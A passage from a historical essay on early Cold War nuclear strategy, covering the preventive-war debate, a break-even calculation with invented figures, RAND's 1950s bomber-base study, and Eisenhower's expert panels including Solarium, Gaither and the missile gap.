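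Even if the attack had worked, it would only have delayed the Soviet nuclear program unless the United States had a plan for what came next. Soviet scientists would have survived, with every reason to rebuild their laboratories underground and far apart. To stop them, the United States would have had to attack repeatedly, or occupy the largest country in the world and put inspectors who spoke the language in every research institute. It would then have had to do the same to every other country that sought the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Russell at least had an answer to this, because his world government was supposed to control all weapons permanently.

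The remaining premise was that war was nearly certain. Russell's three alternatives left out peaceful coexistence, although he had sketched something like it in 1945, when he suggested that the United States might lead a defensive alliance strong enough to deter any attacker. Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the chances of coexistence in 1948. American military studies from the period concluded that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years and would fight only if it misjudged the risks. Kennan had described Soviet caution in similar terms. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study from the Pentagon's archives, counts his view among the reasons preventive war was never seriously considered, though it gives more weight to Americans' moral aversion to starting wars.

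### The break-even rule

A calculation with invented figures shows how these premises combine. Suppose that war now would kill 20 million people and war later would kill 200 million. Attacking means 20 million deaths for certain, while waiting means an average of 200 million multiplied by the probability of the later war. Attacking therefore saves lives on average only if that probability is more than 20 ÷ 200, or 10 per cent.

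The choice now depends only on the size of the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, waiting leads to 40 million deaths on average, and an attack kills 20 million fewer people than waiting. If the risk is 5 per cent, waiting leads to 10 million deaths on average, and an attack kills 10 million more. Two advisers who agreed about every bomber and target could still give opposite advice if one put the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20.

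Game theory can find the best choice once somebody has filled in the probabilities and the costs, but it could not supply the probability of war, which depended on what Stalin, his successors and several American presidents would do over decades. Blair quotes von Neumann as saying that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but when", which amounts to setting the probability at 100 per cent. A president could have checked the division in his head but not the judgement about Russia, and von Neumann's gifts as a mathematician were little reason to trust that judgement. Kennan, who had spent years studying the Soviet government, had a better claim to be heard on it.

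The figure of 10 per cent also assumes that the attack ends the danger for good. If it has only some chance of doing so, the break-even probability rises to the harm of war now divided by the product of that chance and the harm of war later. An ultimatum lowers the break-even probability, because war now happens only if the other side refuses. The table applies this to a few cases, again with invented figures.

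| Assumptions | Attacking or threatening pays if the later war is more likely than |
| --- | --- |
| War now costs 20 million lives and ends the danger | 10% |
| War now costs 60 million, because the Soviet army takes Western Europe | 30% |
| War now costs 20 million but has only an even chance of preventing the later war | 20% |
| War now costs 60 million and has only an even chance of preventing the later war | 60% |
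| Ultimatum with an 80% chance of acceptance; refusal means a war that costs 20 million | 2% |
| Ultimatum with a 20% chance of acceptance; refusal means a war that costs 20 million | 8% |

Russell's argument therefore depended heavily on his early belief that the Soviets would probably give in, which made the threat seem low-risk. But an ultimatum gives up surprise, and Kennan had warned in his 1947 article that threats could push the Kremlin into a position where it could not yield, even when yielding was sensible. Blitz observes that Russell never answered this warning.

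The rule also treats the probability of a later war as fixed, when American policy could lower it. It ignores the information that waiting brings. A government that waits can still change its mind, which was Smyth's argument about the hydrogen bomb, so asking "Why not today?" makes sense only if nothing can be learned by waiting. Finally, the rule treats deliberately killing 20 million people as equal to accepting a risk that would kill 20 million on average, which many people who accept the arithmetic would reject.

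### Truman's refusal

Truman's government gave its fullest answer in April 1950 in NSC 68, a National Security Council paper written by Nitze's group. The group took the case for war seriously. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in everything but name, and that free countries would probably never mobilise properly except in a war. NSC 68 called the second point "a powerful argument in the light of history".

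It rejected the conclusion mainly because the attack would not work. American offensive power was limited to atomic weapons, which by themselves would not make the Kremlin surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States was trying to protect. These objections to the third premise rested on estimates that the government could examine and argue about.

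NSC 68 also opposed a surprise attack on moral and political grounds. It argued that such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". People abroad would be even more likely than Americans to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. Even victory would therefore bring the country little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The paper acknowledged that these considerations could not be measured, but gave them no less weight because of it.

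The government refused preventive war but left pre-emption open. The United States could strike first if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin, and its forces were to be ready to do so. This kept part of what Compton's board had asked for in 1947.

The administration disowned Matthews and Anderson when they spoke out for preventive war that summer. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Time approved of Truman's silencing of officials and opposed preventive war in 1950 without relying on a moral argument. It concluded that the United States would lose more than it gained, and that the facts made the idea "military nonsense".

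### Eisenhower's doubts

Eisenhower came closer to accepting the argument for attacking first. By the time he took office in 1953, the American arsenal was far larger. A panel that Truman had appointed under Oppenheimer was warning that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to devastate the United States, however many the Americans had. *Candor And Korea*, a history of the Eisenhower administration's public language, describes the administration's worry that Americans would not bear the cost of a permanent military build-up.

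In August the Soviets tested their first partly thermonuclear bomb. On 8 September Eisenhower sent Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a memorandum saying that, to deter an attack, the United States would always have to be ready to hit back harder than it could be hit. He feared that if this contest went on indefinitely, the expense would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether its leaders would then have to ask if their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

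Eisenhower's version of the preventive war argument rested on his worry about what decades of armament would do to American society, as well as on the danger of a Soviet attack. He raised it as a question in 1953 and rejected it the next year. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, because with modern weapons it would leave cities in ruins and many thousands dead, and would simply be war. He also asked a group of senior officers what anybody would do with such a victory, which would leave them a starving region without government from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

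The National Security Council (1954) took up a new draft of basic policy that December. The resulting statement said that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and any act meant to provoke war. In a later report, the Council repeated that preventive war was "not an acceptable course" for the United States or its main allies, and concluded that the United States would have to reduce the Soviet threat by other means, such as a safeguarded arms control agreement.

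Eisenhower's objection about victory challenged the fourth premise, which the advocates had thought about least. He had governed part of occupied Germany and knew what it took to run a defeated country. Both presidents could see that the attack might fail, or that winning might be nearly as bad, without first settling how likely a later war was.

### Was it right to refuse?

An online parable set in a future country called Nacirema takes the opposite view. Nacirema has built a terrible new technology and used it on foreign cities. A world-famous genius proposes giving the country's main rival an ultimatum to accept inspection or be destroyed. The politicians do nothing, because the plan has no constituency and would bring them no votes or profits. The rival then builds the technology in half the time the experts expected, and an arms race begins. The ending reveals that Nacirema is America,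 the technology is nuclear fission and the genius is von Neumann.

Commenters on the parable found several mistakes in it. One pointed out that von Neumann had reportedly wanted a surprise attack, and that the ultimatum was Russell's idea. Another mocked the complaint that politicians had lacked the courage to take over the world, and listed what the plan would have required: inspectors everywhere, control over allies as well as enemies, and the will to destroy every challenger. A third thought that Stalin would never have agreed and that America had too few bombs to be sure of winning. A fourth objected that the first Soviet test had not ended America's chance to attack, since the United States kept a large lead in bombs and bombers for years and still chose peace.

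The parable's account of the officials' motives is also poorly supported. Truman's and Eisenhower's officials wrote down why they refused, and their reasons had little to do with votes or profits. And if the genius never advised them to attack, they can't have ignored his advice.

The parable correctly predicts, however, that the survivors will forget how much danger they were in, or will decide that, since they are still alive, the technology cannot have been so dangerous. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* comes close to that reasoning when it treats almost seventy years without the use of nuclear weapons as a sign that the alarm was out of proportion, although it also counts the Cuban missile crisis as a real threat of thermonuclear war.

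Peace is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone in 1950 thought the risk of a later nuclear war was equally likely to be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. Peace was 95 per cent likely in the first case and 50 per cent likely in the second. Having seen peace, that person should still think there was about a one in three chance that the risk had been 50 per cent.

The case for refusing is stronger than the peaceful outcome suggests, because it holds even if the risk of a later war was not small. If an attack would also have meant losing Western Europe, and had only an even chance of preventing a later war, then on the invented figures above that war would have had to be more than 60 per cent likely to justify attacking. Someone who believed, as von Neumann did, that war was certain could still have supported an attack, but he would have needed to be very sure of that, and the people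 who knew most about the Soviet Union were not that sure.

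## The RAND study of bomber bases, 1951 to 1954

People who wanted to attack the Soviet Union assumed that American bombers would be able to take off. In the early 1950s, four analysts at RAND studied what would happen if Soviet bombers struck first. They concluded that the Air Force was planning to move most of its nuclear force, once war began, to bases where a small number of atomic bombs could destroy it. The Air Force had paid for the study and was already building the bases. It resisted the advice for some months, then accepted most of it.

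### A question about where to build

The study began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters in Washington, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would carry out any nuclear attack, was growing fast during the Korean War. Its main new bomber, the B-47, could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The nearest American bases were 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets, so SAC needed airfields overseas.

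Those fields were expensive and politically awkward. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), an official history, describes new airfields in Morocco where the French allowed only two wings of aircraft in peacetime, and where construction was so poor that repair estimates reached $30 million. The base at Thule in Greenland cost more than $200 million.

The Air Staff wanted to know where to put such bases, and RAND could have answered by comparing sites and construction costs. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician new to RAND, thought this left out the main cost, the bombers that would be lost at a badly placed base. He and his colleagues Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen asked instead which combination of bases, bombers, tankers and defences would destroy the most Soviet targets for the money while under attack by Soviet bombers. They gave their full answer in *Selection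 and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), a secret report of nearly 400 pages, numbered R-266.

The RAND study started from the Air Force's own plan for 1956. Under that plan, SAC would have about 1,600 B-47s, including the reconnaissance version, and would keep roughly three-quarters of them on some 30 American fields in peacetime. When war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would fly to overseas bases, stay there for several days before their first strike, and return there after each strike.

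### Four distances

The team compared this plan, with better defences added, to three alternatives, using the same bombers in every case. SAC could operate from overseas bases further back. It could also keep its bombers in the United States and either refuel them in the air or have them land briefly overseas for fuel on the way to the target and back.

Bases close to the target saved fuel and aircraft. Tankers could extend the range of bombers flying from more distant bases, but each extra tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 force that could strike at 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one that needed no refuelling, and at 5,200 nautical miles it cost ten times as much.

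A second distance was from the base to the best place to cross the Soviet border. The Soviet Union had fewer night fighters than day fighters, and bombers coming from the south could fly more of the way in darkness. If bombers always took the short route over the Arctic, Soviet commanders could concentrate their fighters in the north.

Operating a bomber wing overseas cost over 50 per cent more than operating it at home, but the extra cost hardly depended on how far the base was from American supplies. A base that only refuelled aircraft added about 15 per cent to the cost of a wing, not counting the cost of defending the base.

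The last distance was from Soviet airfields to the American base. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within range of Soviet light bombers, and all of them were within range of medium bombers. Moving halfway back was the worst choice, though it looked like a sensible compromise, because SAC would have to pay for many more tankers and its bombers would still be outside the American radar network, where crews could not count on enough warning to take off. Safety improved sharply once the bombers were well inside that network, rather than steadily with distance.

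### Losses on the ground

Even in the United States, the bombers were in danger. With the radar planned for 1956, one mass attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20 per cent. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore wanted more radar and faster evacuation. They even suggested ordering the bombers to take off automatically whenever the number of unidentified aircraft passed a threshold low enough to send SAC into the air two or three times a year.

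There would seldom be time to evacuate the bombers from overseas bases. A 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases. The team examined the usual remedies and found that each worked only while Soviet bombs were few or small. The Soviets could offset the use of more bases by building more bombs, and wider spacing within a base by building bigger ones.

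A bomber that stopped only for fuel would spend two or three hours on a base near Soviet territory, at irregular times, so an attacker would usually find the runway empty. The runways themselves were hard to destroy. An attacker would need about 300 bombs of roughly five megatons each to have an 80 per cent chance of knocking out 35 of 60 refuelling bases.

### The comparison

The team then calculated how much the Air Force would have to spend on each system over three years, beyond the cost of what it already owned, to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets. In the table, the second figure in each cell is the number of B-47s the Air Force would have to buy to replace those it expected to lose on the ground.

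| Soviet bombs aimed at SAC | American bases, refuelling in the air | American bases, refuelling stops overseas | Forward overseas bases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $36.0 billion; 22 | $18.3 billion; 40 | $28.4 billion; 580 |
| 120 | $41.8 billion; 256 | $22.3 billion; 395 | $42.5 billion; 1,500 |
| 240 | $59.6 billion; 977 | $30.2 billion; 913 | $59.8 billion; 3,020 |

In the middle row, SAC would need 2,793 bombers to operate from forward bases: 1,020 to fly the missions, 273 to replace losses in the air and 1,500, more than half the total, to replace losses on the ground. With refuelling stops it would need 1,625, of which 1,230 would fly the missions and 395 would replace losses on the ground. The forward system's extra bombers add $11.5 billion to its cost, and its bases, tankers and defences add another $9.2 billion. It could use $0.5 billion more of what the Air Force already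 owned, which reduces the difference to $20.2 billion.

The gap was wider when the analysts fixed the budget instead of the task. For $40 billion, against the same middling Soviet attack, the force with refuelling stops destroyed 501 targets, the forward force 165 and the air-refuelled force 88. The first two forces had almost the same number of B-47s, 3,787 and 3,767, but the forward force could send only about 1,000 at a time. The force with refuelling stops could send more than 3,000, enough to overwhelm the Soviet fighters.

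Air Force leaders had a serious argument for forward bases: a bomber with a shorter trip can fly more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) addressed it early, in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, and allowed that a force might mount more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from home. In R-266 the team assumed that each forward bomber would make twice as many flights as one based at home. The team still found that the forward force would destroy targets more slowly for the same money, because so much of its budget would go on supplies, defences and bombers lost on the ground.

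### Getting the Air Force to agree

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work. The team finished the first phase in 1953, issued a short summary that March and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. The political scientist Bruce Smith, who interviewed participants for his 1966 history *The RAND Corporation*, counted about ninety briefings.

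SAC was the hardest audience to persuade. General Curtis LeMay, its commander, preferred bombers that flew from home and refuelled in the air, which needed no foreign government's permission. So the team was telling him that the official plan was dangerous and that his preferred alternative cost about twice as much as theirs. The finding that bombers were easy to destroy also came at an awkward time for the Air Force, because the Navy was competing with it for money and a share of the nuclear mission.

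The Air Staff appointed an ad hoc committee to examine the study, and the committee reported on 1 September 1953. By Smith's account, the proposals risked stalling in the departments that had to comment on them, and RAND's leaders bypassed those departments and appealed to General Thomas White, the vice chief of staff. The Soviet thermonuclear test that August made the appeal more urgent. In the autumn the Air Force Council, a committee of senior generals, endorsed the main recommendations. SAC would use its overseas bases mostly for refuelling, the Air Force would strengthen them against atomic attack, and planners would have to take their vulnerability into account.

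### Why the officers accepted it

An Air Force officer could check most of what went into R-266, whereas von Neumann's case for attacking the Soviet Union depended on the probability of a later war, which nobody could check. The officer could measure the distances on a map, he knew how far a B-47 flew, and his own service had supplied many of the costs. The number of bombs the Soviets would have was a guess, but he could accept the ranking without trusting that guess, because the team showed that its preferred system was the cheapest at 30, 120 and 240 bombs.

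The team also tested what would happen if the planners were wrong. If Soviet forces were stronger than expected, a $40 billion force with refuelling stops would still destroy 265 targets, against 67 for the forward force and 13 for the air-refuelled one. The team thought the United States was very unlikely to lose every overseas base, even those in Canada, but wanted to know whether their system would collapse if it did. They found that the United States could convert some B-47s into tankers and send the others on one-way missions.

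It helped that the Air Force could follow the team's advice using the sites it had already chosen and roughly the number of bombers it had planned. It would need to station about half as many people overseas as operating bases would require, and protecting the fixed equipment would cost about $10 million a base. Wohlstetter's team was asking the Air Force to use its bases differently so that it wouldn't lose its bombers on the ground, a loss no general wanted. Oppenheimer's committee, by contrast, had asked the government to give up a weapon, and Kennan had asked it to rethink what nuclear weapons were for.

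The officers still had to accept some large assumptions. In every campaign the Soviet Union struck first, and most of the comparisons used only industrial targets. The team admitted that forward bases would be better for attacking an advancing army's supply lines, where the targets changed quickly. The team also calculated what a surprise attack would do without estimating how likely one was.

### How much was RAND's doing?

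Sceptics argue that SAC was already moving in this direction, and R-266 partly supports them. It says the existing programme had many elements of the system it proposed and was getting closer to it. SAC already had an evacuation plan, and it intended to keep its heavy bombers at home and use overseas fields mainly for staging, which means landing to refuel on the way. Moody adds that LeMay wanted Thule mainly for staging B-47s, and that most of the other fields outside Britain and Morocco were for staging or recovering bombers after a strike.

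R-266, however, places the change in plans for the medium bombers in early 1954, almost a year after the team issued its summary and some months after the Council's decision. The trend that the report described may therefore have been partly the team's own work. Wohlstetter and his colleagues did not invent staging, but they probably gave the Air Force its best reason for applying it to the B-47s, which made up most of the force.

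RAND had an interest in telling the story favorably. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade 1964) collects the lectures from a RAND course for decision-makers, which used the base study as its case history. Smith's account also relied heavily on participants.

The Air Force was slower to protect its bombers at home. In 1956 RAND reported that SAC still reacted too slowly even to evacuate, that many units would get little warning, and that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation. It proposed some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. After 1957 a new jet tanker, the KC-135, made LeMay's preferred method far more practical than it had been with the tankers studied in R-266. The Air Force adopted the advice on overseas bases in 1953, but it altered or postponed much of the rest.

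### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

The solution was short-lived in any case, because evacuating the aircraft required warning. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded that the defences they had just recommended would be "entirely ineffective" against a long-range missile that arrived with almost no warning. By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters for the aircraft, since the early missiles would often miss.

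The 1956 report also extended the base study into a general argument for second-strike capability. A large but unprotected force could even invite an attack, because the enemy could win by striking first, but not otherwise. RAND did not see striking first as a solution for the United States, because an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide on it, and might reveal its intentions.

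Wohlstetter's ideas reached the Gaither committee, one of Eisenhower's expert panels, in 1957. He made them public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which RAND issued in November 1958. *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. The essay extended R-266's analysis of SAC's bases to the whole American deterrent. Some readers took it as a case against overseas bases. Wohlstetter replied to one of them, a General Smith, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. He called the bases "indispensable" and explained that he had discussed only their use in supporting the deterrent force.

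To call the balance of terror delicate in his essay, Wohlstetter had to believe that Soviet leaders might risk striking first. The base study had not needed this premise, because the Air Force could sensibly choose the safer bases whether or not an attack was likely, as long as they were also cheaper. The 1956 report had supported the premise with the example of Pearl Harbor. In late November 1941 American officers thought the hazards were too great for Japan to attack, while the Japanese, who had put their chances at between 40 and 60 per cent, were already committed to trying. This is good evidence that governments sometimes take such gambles, but much weaker evidence about Soviet leaders in 1959, whom Kennan thought cautious.

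## Eisenhower and his expert panels, 1953 to 1961

Wohlstetter's warning about vulnerable bombers reached Eisenhower in November 1957, in a panel's report that also called for nationwide fallout shelters and several times as many missiles. Eisenhower acted on the warning but rejected most of the other recommendations. He took expert advice seriously. He had begun his first term by having three teams of experts argue in front of him, and he had followed the advice of two earlier panels, on long-range missiles and on surprise attack.

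### Project Solarium

Eisenhower and Dulles thought of the Solarium exercise in the White House solarium in the spring of 1953, and according to *Solarium at 70* it was named after the room. Republicans had attacked containment as too passive in the 1952 campaign and promised to free Eastern Europe, and Eisenhower now had to decide whether to try to do so.

Eisenhower asked three teams each to make the best case they could for a different strategy. Lay (1953) summarised their arguments and estimated costs in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*.

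| Team | Strategy | Main argument | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Contain the Soviet Union with the help of allies, without much increasing the risk of general war | Time favours the West, and Soviet power will decline if the West stays strong | About $40 billion a year in the long run |
| B | Draw a line around the Soviet bloc and announce that any military advance across it means general war | A clear threat deters better than fighting small wars along the edge | No lower than current spending, but steadier |
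| C | Break up the Soviet bloc with propaganda, covert action and military pressure | Time favours the Soviets, who within five years will be able to devastate the United States | $60 billion a year at first, under $45 billion by 1958 |

Eisenhower (1953), in *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, asked for the State Department's best people and attached a working plan. Three teams would spend about six weeks at the National War College in Washington. The CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department would brief them all, so that they started from the same facts. Each team would rehearse before a panel of critics, revise its case and rehearse again. The teams would also meet often to hear about each other's work. The cover story was a review of national security education, and outside experts would answer questions without learning the real purpose.

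Kennan led Team A, although Dulles had just let him leave the Foreign Service without another post. He therefore got to defend his policy, which the Republicans had campaigned against, before the new president. The teams presented on 16 July. Team C told the Council that the Soviet Union would not fall apart but "must and can be shaken apart". Team A asked what the United States would put in place of the Soviet government if it won a war, much as Eisenhower asked his officers the following year. Lay recorded that nobody could reconcile Team A's position with Team C's.

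Eisenhower combined the teams' strategies anyway. The policy he approved in October 1953 kept Team A's patience and reliance on allies, used the nuclear threat as Team B had proposed, and allowed some of Team C's covert action. He never seriously tried to free Eastern Europe by force. Political scientists later called this kind of procedure "multiple advocacy".

All three teams in the exercise thought that the country could afford whatever defence it needed, up to the limit of what its economy could produce. Eisenhower believed that decades of heavy military spending would damage the free economy it was supposed to protect, but no team had the job of arguing this. His Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, did make that argument to him.

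### The missile committee and the Killian panel

In 1953 the Air Force's Atlas project to build an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, was moving slowly. The Air Force wanted the warhead to land within 1,500 feet of its target after a flight of more than 5,000 miles, which no guidance system could then do. That autumn Trevor Gardner, a civilian official in the Air Force, asked von Neumann to lead a committee of scientists and engineers to reexamine the problem.

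The committee reported in February 1954 that the requirement was out of date. Designers could soon make hydrogen warheads light enough for a missile. The distance at which a bomb destroys buildings grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches about ten times as far. A missile with such a warhead could miss by two or three nautical miles and still destroy a city. The lighter warhead also meant the missile could be smaller. The committee thought the United States could have its first missiles in about six years if it put the project under new management. Augenstein reached much the same conclusion at RAND that month.

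The Air Force gave the job to a new organisation under General Bernard Schriever, and in September 1955 Eisenhower made the ICBM the country's top research priority. Atlas flew its full range in November 1958, and the first few missiles were ready for use the next autumn. The government took the committee's advice, and it was good. The advice rested on physics and engineering, unlike von Neumann's view that war with Russia was certain, and each test flight would show whether the committee was right.

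Eisenhower asked for the second study himself. In March 1954 he told a group of scientists that he was worried about surprise attack, and James Killian, the president of MIT, organised a panel that reported in February 1955. The panel recommended giving the ICBM the highest priority and developing a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles that could be based on ships as well as on land. The Navy's version became Polaris, which a submarine could fire from under water. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Because an attacker could not destroy missiles on a submarine it could not find, Polaris gave the United States a second-strike capability that did not depend on warning.

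Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's intelligence group. In November 1954, before the panel reported, he and Killian persuaded Eisenhower to have the CIA build the U-2, a spy plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. The Air Force then believed that the Soviets were mass-producing a new long-range jet bomber. The first U-2 flights over Soviet territory, in July 1956, photographed nine bomber bases and found none of these bombers. After that, Eisenhower sometimes had his own evidence to compare with what advisers told him about Soviet forces.

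### The Gaither report

The third panel began in April 1957, when the National Security Council wanted to know how the government could best protect civilians in a nuclear attack. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, agreed to direct the study, and Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, took over when Gaither fell ill. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), Sprague recalled that Gaither and RAND's other trustees heard the argument at a briefing that the best protection for civilians was a bomber force nobody would dare attack, and that the panel widened its study to cover the bomber force as well. More than ninety people worked on it. Nitze, by now out of government, drafted much of the final text.

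The Gaither committee, formally the Security Resources Panel, reported in 1957, five weeks after Sputnik. It thought Strategic Air Command (SAC) could lose most of its bombers to a surprise attack when international tension was low, and that by 1959 the Soviets might have ICBMs against which SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable". It said the next two years were critical.

The panel gave the highest priority to measures that would deter an attack:

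- keeping bombers on alert and spreading them over more airfields;
- radar that could detect missiles;
- raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of medium-range missiles from 60 to 240;
- getting Polaris to sea sooner.

These would have cost $19 billion over five years. Protecting civilians, with fallout shelters and better air and missile defences, would have cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year, and the full programme would have added almost a third to that in 1961, its most expensive year.

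The panel wanted 600 American ICBMs to match the force it expected the Soviets to have, but it never estimated how many missiles that force would include. It admitted that none of its figures for Soviet forces could be exact, and that the government had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do.

### What Eisenhower accepted and refused

Gaither presented the main findings on 4 November 1957, and the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Eisenhower's response. He thought American forces were stronger than the panel believed, because they could attack from bases all around the Soviet Union and aircraft would still do most of the damage in a war for the next five years. Days earlier, a group of scientists had told him that the country was not behind, though it would have to work hard to stay level. He also thought the panel had left out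 the hardest problem, which was getting Americans to carry a moderate burden until the Soviet Union changed from within. They would carry a heavy one for a couple of years, but that change might take forty. Someone had advised him to call for a short burst of effort, but he thought that would be misleading.

Three days later the full Council heard the report. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever its effect on the people. Dulles pointed out that the Soviets had made their greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. He thought the United States could lose the contest actually under way, which was political and economic, by spending too much on weapons and shelters.

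After the meeting Sprague told Eisenhower and a few others privately how few of SAC's bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. Dulles asked a question, Eisenhower thanked Sprague, and they adjourned. But Eisenhower seems to have taken the point. Another State Department *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that on 11 November he named the alert and dispersal of SAC as one of the two most important additions to the defence budget, along with better military pay. He was also willing to speed up Polaris, pay for a reconnaissance satellite and build up medium-range missiles to 240 in 1963, which was the number the panel had recommended, but several years later. He thought he could do it all for about $39.5 billion. The Defense Department was already working on some of this, so the panel can take only part of the credit.

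Eisenhower did not accept the proposal to build shelters. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records a long argument about it in January 1958. Leo Hoegh, the civil defence administrator, said the shelters would cost $22.5 billion and might save 50 million lives, which comes to $450 a life. Even if the chance of nuclear war were only 10 per cent, they would cost an average of $4,500 for each life saved, which is cheap.

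Hoegh's colleagues mostly objected on other grounds. Dulles thought America's allies could not afford such shelters and would feel abandoned, and that a nation building them would look less willing to retaliate. Strauss wondered whether the Soviets might attack before the shelters were finished. Air Force General Nathan Twining, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that fallout shelters would not save the cities, where the factories and most of the taxpayers were. Vice President Nixon expected Congress to make "an unmitigated mess" of it. Eisenhower thought a war on the scale Hoegh described would leave no country to come back to. The budget office added that the panel's top-priority measures would fit within existing taxes, but the shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit.

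That summer, the five shelter measures that Hoegh had agreed with the budget office came to about $11 million, according to the State Department's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting*. Overall, Eisenhower altered the advice he was given. He took the cheaper measures to protect the bombers, slowed the missile programme and refused nearly all of the civil defence.

### The missile gap

At the end of the November meeting Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the report stayed secret. It stayed secret for about six weeks. On 20 December Chalmers Roberts described it in the *Washington Post* as portraying a country "in the gravest danger in its history". Democrats demanded the text, and Eisenhower refused to release it. The government kept it classified until 1973, when the *New York Times*, after an initial refusal, won its release on appeal to a committee chaired by Eisenhower's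 son John.

For the next three years Eisenhower's opponents accused him of letting the Soviets get ahead, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence agencies took the danger seriously too. In early 1960 they expected the Soviets to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force expected more.

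The U-2 had found no ICBMs deployed outside the test ranges, but Eisenhower could not say so in public without admitting that he was sending spy planes over the Soviet Union. The Soviet government knew about the flights because its radar had tracked them, but Khrushchev could avoid a public humiliation as long as neither side mentioned them. Eisenhower also worried about provoking the Soviets and allowed only about two dozen flights over their country in four years, so intelligence agencies could not rule out missiles in the places nobody had photographed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down one of the planes, and the Paris summit planned for that month collapsed.

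Satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist then advising the Pentagon, gives the true figure in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) as four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones, a gap of ten to one in favour of the United States. Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better ICBM because the first was huge, took hours to fuel and needed an expensive launch site.

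Ellsberg went to RAND in the summer of 1958, when secret forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were at their highest. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem of surprise attack and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it.

He and his colleagues went wrong partly because of the intelligence they were allowed to see. They worked from classified estimates, many of them from the Air Force, which paid for RAND and wanted more missiles and bombers. Most of the group had no clearance for the U-2 photographs and did not know there was better evidence, but they had seen enough secrets to feel well informed.

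But they also made a mistake in reasoning. They calculated how many missiles the Soviets could build and assumed that a government bent on conquest would build that many. When the true number came out, Ellsberg saw that it undermined the assumption as well as the calculation. The years around 1960 were the Soviets' one chance to get enough missiles to disarm the United States, and they had not tried. RAND's study of bomber bases had avoided this problem because its advice did not depend on guessing the number of Soviet bombs.

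The Gaither report made the fear of a missile gap more credible and gave a date for the gap, but the large estimates of Soviet missiles came from the intelligence agencies. The congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production was too harsh when it charged in 1976 that the report had "invented the first missile gap".

### Did Eisenhower judge better than his experts?

Eisenhower, not the panel, was right about the missile gap. U-2 photographs cannot have told him much in November 1957, although his admirers often credit them for his judgment. The panel was worried about missiles that the Soviets might deploy two years later, which no aircraft could photograph. Some of the panel's members had also seen very sensitive intelligence. In the minutes, Eisenhower argues from geography, the strength of his bombers and what the public would tolerate, and never from photographs, though many of the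 people in the room may not have been cleared to hear about them. The U-2 does more to explain why he held out in 1959 and 1960.

Eisenhower's experience commanding the Allied armies in Europe helped, because generals could not easily frighten him with claims about what an enemy might do. He knew that an attack that looks easy in a study requires thousands of people and machines to work at the same moment. But he had also wanted to hold spending down since before he took office, so he would probably have resisted a $44 billion programme even if the Soviets had been building missiles as fast as they could. He was lucky that Khrushchev decided to wait. His refusal is still defensible because he took the inexpensive precautions that would have mattered most if the panel had been right. By 1960 about a third of SAC's bombers were on alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes.

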